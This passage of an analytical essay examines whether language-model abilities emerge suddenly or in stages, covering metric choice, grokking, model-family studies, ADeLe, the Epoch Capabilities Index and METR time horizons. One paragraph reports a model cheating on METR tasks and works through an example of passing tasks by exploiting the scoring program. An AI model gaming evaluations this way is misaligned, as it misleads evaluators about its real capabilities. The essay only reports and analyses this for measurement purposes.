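Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 and its relatives, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the score. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as models grew when an answer had to match exactly, but performance improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer.

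They also wrote more questions, because a short test can make a weak ability look absent. A model that gets 0.2% of sums right has an 82% chance of getting none right in a test of 100, but it should get about 20 right in a test of 10,000. With the longer tests, even the smallest models did better than chance. However, they had only four model sizes to test, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Their evidence that the rise is smooth therefore has the same gap as the earlier evidence that it is sudden.

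They then surveyed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Emergent abilities appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring measures. More than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model's most probable option is correct. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two measures, since common measures will account for most results of any kind. A direct test is more convincing. For several multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped, they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model gives to the options are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

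Schaeffer and colleagues produced apparent jumps in ability on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious, stating that some abilities previously called emergent appear to be mirages and that language models may still have emergent abilities that are not mirages.

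### What the change of score doesn't settle

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that LaMDA's loss improved with size even while its accuracy stayed near chance, so the smaller models were improving in a way that accuracy didn't capture. But on three of these tasks, the loss also began to improve faster at the size where accuracy took off. The jumps also remained when they used scores that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of those scores have thresholds too. BLEU, for example, compares sequences of up to four tokens, so it can give a perfect three-word answer a zero.

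The explanation is also less complete for multiple-choice tests than for long answers. A model's answer to a single question changes from wrong to right when the correct option becomes more probable than every wrong one, for example when its probability rises from 24% to 26% while the most probable wrong option stays at 25%. The total score on a benchmark rises gradually if its questions change at different model sizes, so the scoring rule can produce a jump in the total only if most of them change at about the same size.

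Continuous scores don't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models saved partway through training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve sharply once the loss on ordinary text fell below a certain value. This conflicts with the LaMDA result, though the two studies used different models and tasks. A sharp upturn is also weaker evidence of a new stage than a discontinuity would be, because performance can improve faster without changing in kind.

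The dispute continues. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought Schaeffer and colleagues had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the abilities as appearing abruptly, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls their suddenness contested.

Giving credit for each correct digit can hide a change in a model's method, although giving credit only for perfect answers can exaggerate a change in accuracy. Suppose three models are asked to add 4,871 and 3,566, which make 8,437. The first only estimates the thousands, so it can get the 8 and miss the rest. The second adds each column but never carries, so it answers 7,337, which has two correct digits. The third carries and gets all four. Scores of 1, 2 and 4 digits look like steady progress, even though each model uses a different method.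 To identify the method, a researcher has to look at the errors, as Siegler did with the balance scale.

Average loss can hide sudden changes for another reason. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and others that networks learn many discrete skills. Suppose a network learns a thousand such skills, each suddenly and at a different time, and each accounts for a thousandth of the loss. The total loss will fall in steps too small to see, but a task that needs ten of the skills will become possible only when the network has learned the last of them.

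### When only a pass counts

In many uses, a partly correct answer is useless. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one misplaced bracket may not run. For a company that needs a model to pass the exam in the table, the 8-billion-parameter model is of almost no use, while the 32-billion one nearly always works. This jump in usefulness is as real as the smooth rise in the average score, and it matters more to the company. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgement has such thresholds.

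Their argument therefore counts more against unpredictability than against sharpness. Someone who had tested the four smallest models in the table could have used the five-point gain per doubling to predict that a pass would become likely at around 16 billion parameters, provided they knew the pass mark and the trend continued. Wei and colleagues point out that their own measurements of loss did not let them predict where accuracy would rise sharply.

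A jump in usefulness is still not a change of stage. The models on either side of the pass mark may answer the same kinds of question in the same way, with one slightly more reliable. Raising the pass mark from 240 to 260 would move the jump from 16 billion parameters to 32 billion without changing any of the models, and a stage boundary shouldn't depend on where the pass mark is set.

### Three comparisons

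Claims about sudden improvement can refer to three different comparisons.

| What researchers compare | What usually stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| One model at several points in its training | Design, size and source of training text | Amount of training |
| Models of different sizes from one family | Design and source of training text | Size, and often the amount of training |
| Successive commercial systems | Often little besides the developer | Size, text, training methods, instructions and tools |

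Only repeated tests of one model during training follow a single learner over time, like testing the same child every month. Comparing models of different sizes is more like testing children of different ages, except that a small model never grows into a large one. Comparing commercial systems is like comparing pupils who took different courses at different schools.

### Sudden changes while one network trains

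The clearest abrupt changes come from small networks that train for a long time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reviews this research, which began when Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic. On a clock with 97 hours, for example, 60 + 50 = 13, and there are 9,409 such sums. Researchers train the network on some of the sums and hold back the rest.

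At first the networks got the training sums right but did no better than chance on unseen ones, so they had memorised answers without finding the rule. Many rounds of training later, their accuracy on unseen sums rose suddenly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Whether it happened depended on the variety of the training examples and on the strength of weight decay, which keeps a network's connections from growing too large. The training loss was already close to zero and did not reflect the change.

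Later studies looked inside such networks. Hong and Hong report that the structures that carry out the calculation formed gradually while accuracy on unseen sums stayed flat, and that accuracy jumped once these structures passed a threshold. At about the same time, the entropy of the internal representations, a continuous measure of how spread out they are, dropped suddenly. The evidence from inside the networks is therefore mixed, showing a gradual build-up and then a sudden reorganisation.

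Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel developed a mathematical theory of grokking in two-layer networks. In their theory, memorising and generalising are two stable states, and the network switches to generalising when that state becomes more favourable. Hong and Hong report that this system shows hysteresis, one of the signs of a stage transition that van der Maas and Molenaar looked for in children. Grokking is the best candidate for such a transition in any neural network, because accuracy jumps and the network's organisation changes too.

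A network's switch from memorising sums to using the rule for adding on a clock still doesn't meet every condition for a stage. In Piaget's theory the higher stage includes the lower one, but a network that has learned the rule no longer needs its memorised sums. Such tasks also have a single exact rule and few possible examples, and the network is trained on those examples many times. A large language model is typically trained on most of its text only a few times, and its tasks seldom reduce to one rule.

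For their own experiment, Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. During training, they tracked the average length of the words it produced, how many were real words and how varied its vocabulary was. They also compared the variation in these counts with what random, independent events would give. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same point early in training, when the output changed from fragments to recognisable words. The loss on training text and on unseen text showed nothing unusual.

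Hong and Hong regard this as a genuine reorganisation because their measures are continuous and shifted together. But the measures describe the text the network wrote, not its internal workings. A word with one wrong letter usually doesn't count as correct, so, as with the five-token answers, a steady gain in accuracy per letter would make the share of correct words rise much more steeply. The other measures depend on much the same change from fragments to words, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The experiment shows that even a tiny model's writing can change quickly without a visible change in its loss, which fits both a reorganisation and a scoring effect.

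### Tests within families of models

Models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. The eight versions of GPT-3 were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, but the largest LaMDA model was trained on 674 billion and the 29-billion-parameter version on 132 billion. Any jump in ability between the two LaMDA models could come from the fivefold difference in training text as easily as from the difference in size.

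*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) separated the two. It tested six models from the openly available Pythia family, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each model did four kinds of simple task, such as giving the right answer despite distracting words. Xun fixed the analysis and decision rules before collecting the main data, so nobody could choose a threshold afterwards to produce a jump.

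Xun made three measurements. The first used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the network's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored at least 0.99 at every model size from the first point tested in training. The second measured how strongly the model's output favoured the right answer. This rose gradually, from 0.53 to 0.97 in the model with 2.8 billion parameters and from 0.52 to 0.91 in the largest. The third pushed the internal activity in the direction the probe had identified, to see whether the answer changed. In 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training time, the effect was no different from that of a random push.

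These results don't look like an ability that switches on at a particular size. The output measure ended higher in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in one four times as large, and the largest model passed 0.9 only at the last point in training. About a third of the 191 series that Xun could analyse moved backwards during training. But the formal result was indeterminate for both size and training time. The estimated effect of size was compatible with abilities appearing earlier, later or at the same time in larger models. Six model sizes are too few to exclude a threshold, and the tasks required little reasoning.

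Another study reached a much more confident conclusion from weaker data. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) declared the hypothesis of smooth scaling false in four families of models. They required three statistical methods for finding breaks to agree, but the fitted series had only three model sizes (4, 9 and 27 billion parameters).

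Three model sizes are too few to test for a break, because a line with a bend at the middle point fits any three points exactly and no data are left to show that it is wrong. The sizes are also unevenly spaced. The step from 4 to 9 billion parameters is about 1.2 doublings, and the step from 9 to 27 billion is about 1.6. A score that rose by half a point per doubling would gain 0.6 points and then 0.8, which could look like acceleration to someone who treated the steps as equal. The study also used other language models to score conversations about emotional support, so even a real break would be weak evidence about reasoning depth.

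A convincing test would need perhaps ten or more model sizes, closely spaced around the suspected threshold. The models should train on the same text for the same number of steps, with several copies of each size starting from different random values. Without those copies, an unlucky training run at one size could look like a threshold.

### Successive commercial systems

When people say that AI suddenly became able to do something, they usually mean that a new product can do what the old one could not. Comparing products is the least informative of the three comparisons about stages, because so much changes between products. Wei and colleagues gave an early example. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while two larger models, LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion, did not. They suggested that better training data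 and changes in design might explain the difference.

The size at which an ability appears also falls as developers learn how to train for it. Following written instructions first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon achieved it with 11 billion. In 2022, chains of thought helped LaMDA with mathematical word problems only at 68 billion parameters. The smallest reasoning model that He and colleagues tested had only 1.5 billion and relied heavily on its chain of thought. A threshold that moves this far is a property of the training method used at the time rather than of the ability.

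Scores can also drop suddenly. Huang and colleagues rated how well models refrain from giving advice to someone who only wants to be heard. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the rating fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. When they told GPT-5 to listen and not to solve the problem, its rating rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. GPT-5 could hold back advice but didn't do so by default. A sudden gain between two products can likewise come from something other than a change in ability, such as new default instructions.

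### Defining emergence by what happens inside

Some philosophers and scientists would settle the dispute by defining emergence differently. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) treats an emergent ability as one that belongs to the network as a whole and arises from the interaction of many simple units, none of which has it. He argues that research should focus on the changes inside a network that produce new abilities, not on the debate about scores and loss thresholds.

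This definition doesn't depend on a scoring rule, but Havlík's broad form of it covers too much. His own example is recognising cats, which no single unit does, and a network can get better at it gradually. If nearly everything a network learns is emergent, the word no longer distinguishes sudden changes from gradual ones. A narrower version would cover only cases where the network's internal organisation changes, as in grokking. It would match the definition of a stage better than a jump in accuracy does, and would supply the separately measured cause that Brainerd demanded.

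Such a definition has to account for the possibility that a change inside a network may have no effect on what the network can do. In Xun's results, the probe's signal inside the models grew up to 57 times stronger during training, while its measured influence on the answer remained tiny. Researchers would therefore have to show that the new structure causes the new ability, for example by disabling the structure and checking that the ability disappears. They can do this with open models, but only the developers can do it with most commercial ones.

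### Predicting a jump in advance

If a jump appears only because the test has a pass mark, a smooth score should make it predictable. If the jump comes from a reorganisation inside the model, smaller models may show no sign of it, and developers would need a measure of internal progress. The loss threshold in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* might help in both cases, because developers can track loss during training. But researchers found that threshold by studying models that had already crossed it. Caballero and colleagues, whose work Schaeffer and colleagues discuss, fit performance with several power laws joined at break points. Such a curve can describe a past jump well, but data from small models alone may not show where the next break will be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, still lists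 forecasting such thresholds as an open problem.

A fair test must state the forecast before anyone trains the larger model. For the exam in the table, a researcher could measure the models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and publish the prediction that a 32-billion-parameter model will average 65% and pass 98% of the time. If the model then averages about 65%, the sudden rise in passes needs no further explanation. An average of 85% would mean that the smooth trend had broken and would give researchers a reason to look inside the model for what changed.

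## Placing many systems on one scale

To forecast how a larger model will perform, researchers need a scale that stays useful longer than any single test. Most benchmarks separate the leading models for a few years at most, because those models soon answer nearly every question. Scores from different tests also can't be compared directly. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by rating how demanding each question is, by fitting one formula to many published scores, and by measuring how long tasks take people. Each method places systems on a continuous scale, which suits differences in degree, but it is less clear that any of these scales could reveal a stage.

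### Rating what a question demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate every question on 18 scales before any model answers it, a method they call ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Like Commons, they start from the task, but they rate how much of each ability a question needs, while he ranked tasks by how their parts fit together.

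| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences, everyday knowledge |
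| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the question is), volume (how long a competent person would need) |

Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example questions for each level. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look. This question might rate 4 on modelling other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

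GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample as a check. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, so it applies the rubrics much as they do. That doesn't show that the levels are right. The researchers say that no ground truth exists for the levels, so they judge them by whether the ratings predict success.

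To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions on which no other scale has a higher rating. They calculate the model's success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped curve and find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions, of which it got 62% right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title uses this case to explain how ability differs from an average score. Copying the 699 questions at level 5 five hundred times would lower the model's average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

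Estimates above level 5 are less reliable because the ratings stop there. The researchers made every curve approach zero at level 20 and gave that point half the total weight in the fit. An estimated ability of 5.5 or 6 therefore depends partly on this choice.

### From ratings to predictions

Suppose a system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales, and a question has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds the demand on every scale except the second, where it has 2 and needs 4, so it will probably fail. Its surplus of 3 on the third scale doesn't help. If its second ability rose to 4, it would have roughly an even chance.

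The same comparison explains why one model can seem both able and unable to reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands 2, 1 and 0, and the model scored 90.5%. It scored 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, where typical demands are 4 or 5. A single set of abilities fits both results, although each test alone might lead to a different conclusion about whether the model can reason mathematically.

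For more precise predictions, the researchers trained a simple classifier for each of 15 models, using the 19 numbers for each question. They measured each classifier by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Language model trained on the question text |
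|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings held up better on unfamiliar material, which suggests that they capture something general about difficulty. But the prediction score for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of questions that the strongest models get wrong.

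Microsoft's *ADeLe* claims "~88% accuracy" in its predictions for models such as GPT-4o on new tasks. This is probably the AUROC of 0.88 that the preprint reports for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean 88% of the predictions were right, and the preprint reports a lower AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks.

### What current benchmarks demand

The ratings also show whether a benchmark tests what its designers say it does (its construct validity). The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those the questions measure. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the most overlap, with 40% of the abilities on both lists. Nine benchmarks had no overlap, including the LSAT, an American law school admission test. Some of the nine covered too narrow a range of difficulty in the abilities they were supposed to measure.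 A Civil Service exam for logical reasoning also made heavy demands on most of the other scales.

Both faults would make a stage hard to identify. If a benchmark mixes several abilities, the average score can hide a sudden gain in one of them. If all its questions are about equally difficult, a smooth gain can look sudden.

A benchmark can also become harder without demanding more reasoning. The preprint gives the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. Requiring all ten adds horizontal complexity, in Commons's terms, and ADeLe measures it on the volume scale instead of the quantitative one.

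### Levels based on the world's population

Level 3 in logic and level 3 in everyday knowledge needn't be equally rare among people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose defining each level by the share p of the world's population that could answer the question correctly:

level = -log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and a question that one person in 10,000 can answer is at level 4. If B is 3, one person in 81 can answer a level 4 question. The researchers estimate a separate base for each scale, using results from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and from three other sources. On the aligned scales, current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

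The school tests covered particular age groups in particular countries, so the researchers gave a language model each question, a description of the people who had answered it and their success rate, and asked it to estimate the success rate for the whole world's population. They tested this approach by predicting the results of a full sample from its subgroups. The best versions made small errors and mostly preserved the order of difficulty. The final estimates can't be checked directly, though, because nobody has tested a sample of all humanity.

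These levels make claims about human-level AI more exact, but they are marks on a continuous scale of rarity. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 900 can answer falls just below level 3, and a question that one in 1,100 can answer falls just above it, though the two are almost equally hard.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organisation Epoch AI starts from benchmark scores and estimates difficulty from them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each model and benchmark, the expected score is

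score = 1/(1 + exp(-slope × (capability - difficulty)))

This is the Rasch formula with a slope for each benchmark, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 (capability 1.81) should score about 32%, and o1 at its high setting (capability 2.28) should score about 75%.

Benchmarks can share a scale because some models have taken several of them. If an old model took only an easy test and a new one took only a hard test, a third model's scores on both show how much harder the second test is. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope to bring the predicted scores as close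 as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the results equally well. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes changes no prediction, and neither does adding 10 to every capability and difficulty. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These two values are conventions, like the 0 and 100 degrees that the Celsius scale assigns to water's freezing and boiling points.

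An index value can be converted back into expected scores. For example, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an index of 141.96. According to Epoch AI, it scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

The formula predicts most benchmarks well. For those with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. Estimates at the top of the scale are less certain, because very different capabilities all produce benchmark scores near 100%. In a simplified model of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% at 176 ± 4. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks that nearly every model fails.

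### Were reasoning models a step?

OpenAI released the first versions of o1 in September 2024 and the full model that December. Between June and December, the best score on Epoch's index rose from 130.0 to 142.7. At the later rate of 14 to 15 points a year, it would have risen about 7 points in that time. The extra five or six points equal four or five months of progress at that rate.

If the extra points were a one-off gain, the index should then have risen at its old rate from a higher starting point. If reasoning models had changed the rate of progress, the index should have kept rising faster than before. A new stage would also require a break between the systems on either side of the change, and a difference in how their reasoning is organised.

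The table uses Ho and colleagues' original scale. The last column converts capability into METR's time horizon using their formula, which they found explained 85% of the variation.

| Model | Release | Capability | Gain per year since the previous row | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 0.17 | 8 minutes |
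| o1 (high) | December 2024 | 2.28 | 0.94 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 2.65 | 0.56 | 181 minutes |

The rate of progress after o1 was about three times the rate before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the slope seems to have steepened. The half-year in between was faster still, which suggests a one-off gain as well. But the slow early rate depends on GPT-4, which was unusually strong when it came out. In its own analysis, which covers more models, Epoch AI estimated that the slope increased by about 90% in April 2024, before any reasoning model was available, so reasoning models can't be the whole cause.

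On the capability scale, progress was fastest in the six months that ended with o1. The last column gives the horizon in minutes, which grew by about 6 minutes a month in that period and about 17 minutes a month over the next eight months. The minutes are calculated from the capability scores, so whether o1 looks like a step depends on the unit. *General capability* makes a similar point by comparing the index to IQ, where a gain from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as one from 100 to 115 or from 115 to 130.

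There is also no gap between reasoning models and the rest. Ho and colleagues list the capabilities of 17 well-known models. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, has 2.09, close to the 2.16 of o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The two widest gaps, between Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 and between o3-mini and o4-mini, each separate models of the same kind. The list is only a selection, but if the models formed two separate clusters, it should show some sign of them.

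The ADeLe profiles are better evidence of a difference in kind. Reasoning models improved most in logic, quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, while knowledge depended mainly on a model's size. On questions about relevant information and other minds, reasoning models had some success even at the highest levels, while most other models stopped at about level 4. However, only about 300 questions were about other minds.

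The evidence fits a faster rate of progress, perhaps with a one-off gain worth a few months, better than it fits a new stage. The jump had a sudden cause, a change in how developers trained the models, so it fails van der Maas and Molenaar's test for a transition. A small reasoning model can also be strong in logic and weak in knowledge, which is a new profile but doesn't place it simply above a large ordinary model.

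### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon is expressed in human working time, a unit that doesn't depend on other AI systems. For each system, METR's researchers fit an S-shaped curve that relates the success rate on a set of tasks, mostly in software, to the logarithm of the time the tasks take skilled people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

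Suppose a system's odds of success double whenever a task takes half as long, and its 50% horizon is four hours. It will succeed on 67% of two-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. A second system with the same 50% horizon, but whose odds quadruple with each halving, would have an 80% horizon of two hours. Someone who needs reliable work would prefer the second system, although the 50% horizon is the same for both.

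METR's January 2026 table listed a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, beyond which its current tasks don't give reliable measurements.

How METR scores cheating can affect its results as much as the tasks do. In June 2026 it published widely different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a system attempts 100 eight-hour tasks, completes 40 honestly, passes 30 by exploiting the scoring program and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the researchers exclude those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With the first curve described above, the corresponding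 50% horizons would be 5.3, 10.7 and 18.7 hours.

The horizon is also a single number, and a long task may consist of many easy parts. The ADeLe Team points out that METR's measure closely resembles volume, one of ADeLe's 18 scales, and argues that a single dimension explains and predicts less than several. METR's advantage is that it measures human time directly, whereas ADeLe relies on a language model's rating.

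The 50% and 80% horizons are points on a smooth curve, not boundaries in the system, and a researcher could just as well report the 60% point.

### What the formulas take for granted

Item response models, which include the Rasch model, assume that ability is continuous. According to Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, their main purpose is to establish a person's position on that continuum. A good fit to the data doesn't show that ability is continuous, because these models can also fit data from test-takers who fall into distinct groups.

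Suppose there are only two kinds of system. Novices get 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones, and experts get 95% of both. A Rasch analysis could still give novices an ability of 0, experts 5.9, easy questions a difficulty of -2.9 and hard ones 2.9. These numbers reproduce three of the four success rates, but they predict almost 100% for experts on easy questions instead of 95%. A researcher who looked only at the fit would probably be satisfied, and might describe a system with an ability of 3 even though none exists.

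Other statistical models don't assume a single continuum. de Ayala (2022) covers two of them in *Appendices A–G for The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory*. Latent class analysis sorts test-takers into groups, each with its own success rate on every question. A mixture Rasch model gives each group its own scale, so a question can be hard for one group and easy for another.

Researchers could fit a continuous model and a grouped model to the same answers, then compare how well each predicts answers held back from the fitting. If a grouped model predicts better with only two or three groups, and few systems fall near the boundaries, that would be evidence of stages. Better prediction with twenty groups would mean little, because a model with enough groups can imitate a continuum. The test requires each system's answer to each question, but Epoch's index uses only total scores on each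 benchmark.

The S-shaped curve is also an assumption. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others but keep the models in the same order. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* lists this choice of curve among the caveats to treating such scales as measurement, along with the possibility that the scores reflect more than one dimension.

### How many abilities do the scores need?

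A model's position on one benchmark largely predicts its position on others, as we would expect if all benchmarks measured a single ability. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension dominates the 39 benchmarks in its data. "Claudiness" refers to the pattern that remains after removing that dimension. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. They consider this weak evidence that developers specialise.

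Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged four to twelve, taller children tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, not because they are one ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges the same effect in AI, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A fairer test would compare models released within a few months of each other.

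Even the definition of general ability is open to dispute. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. A system could therefore gain many new abilities without becoming more general in this sense. Krakauer applies psychologists' methods to 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, treating each model as a test-taker.

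Studies have found different numbers of dimensions. The ADeLe Team lists one that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), one that found a single general factor, and Epoch's, which found two. It attributes the differences to changing sets of models and benchmarks. These methods detect only abilities on which the models differ. If every model of one generation can write grammatical sentences, grammar will not show up as a factor, though it would have been a major one a few years earlier.

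ADeLe avoids this problem by fixing its scales in advance, but it may not need all 18. The preprint reports that six of them predicted success nearly as well as the full set. In the benchmarks studied, ratings for learning and abstraction also correlated above 0.8 with those for logical reasoning and for one aspect of critical thinking.

The clearest evidence against a single scale comes from adding people. Most people solve the abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark almost perfectly but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many language models show the opposite pattern. On one scale, the people would have to be both above and below the models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, θ1 to θ4, and each benchmark four weights, w1 to w4:

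score = g + (1 - g)/(1 + exp(-(w1θ1 + w2θ2 + w3θ3 + w4θ4 - difficulty)))

Here g is the score expected from guessing. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks) and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests). This version predicted scores the researchers had left out much better than a single scale did. In the summer of 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning but below human experts in fluid intelligence.

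The evidence for these four abilities is weaker than the evidence against a single ability. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that a new model in a family usually improves on the previous one. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence. The human lead in legacy QA is an artefact, because no leading model had taken most of the tests that define that ability.

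The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. The system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2), which fails in ADeLe's example, could use its surplus on the third scale to compensate for its deficit on the second. The Policy Lab's researchers tried a version in which a benchmark needs every skill at once, but the calculation didn't converge. Compensation matters for reasoning depth because knowing a great deal might help a model that is weak in logic answer an exam question, but is less likely to help it through a long chain of dependent steps.

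Profiles are uneven at a finer level too. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues) divides reasoning into 16 operations, such as recalling facts, executing rules and correcting one's own errors. In one test, a model must find the hidden rule behind three numbers, such as 3, 6, 9, by proposing up to 20 other triplets and being told whether each fits. Performance varied widely between operations and was notably poor when models had to monitor their own reasoning.

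Despite this unevenness, systems could still differ in stage on a single ability, but to find such a difference, researchers would have to look for a break on that ability's scale alone.

### Named levels

Some organisations use named levels instead of numbers. Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) defines five levels by comparing systems with people. An "emerging" system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one at least the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one at least the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper applies these levels separately to narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and general ones.

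The order of these levels is fixed only by arithmetic, since anyone who does better than 90% of people also does better than 50%. This is the kind of sequence that Brainerd thought uninformative. A system that moves from the 89th percentile to the 91st becomes an expert without any change in how it works, and a boundary at the 85th percentile would have been just as reasonable. The levels are cut-offs on a continuous scale and don't meet the condition that stages must differ in organisation.

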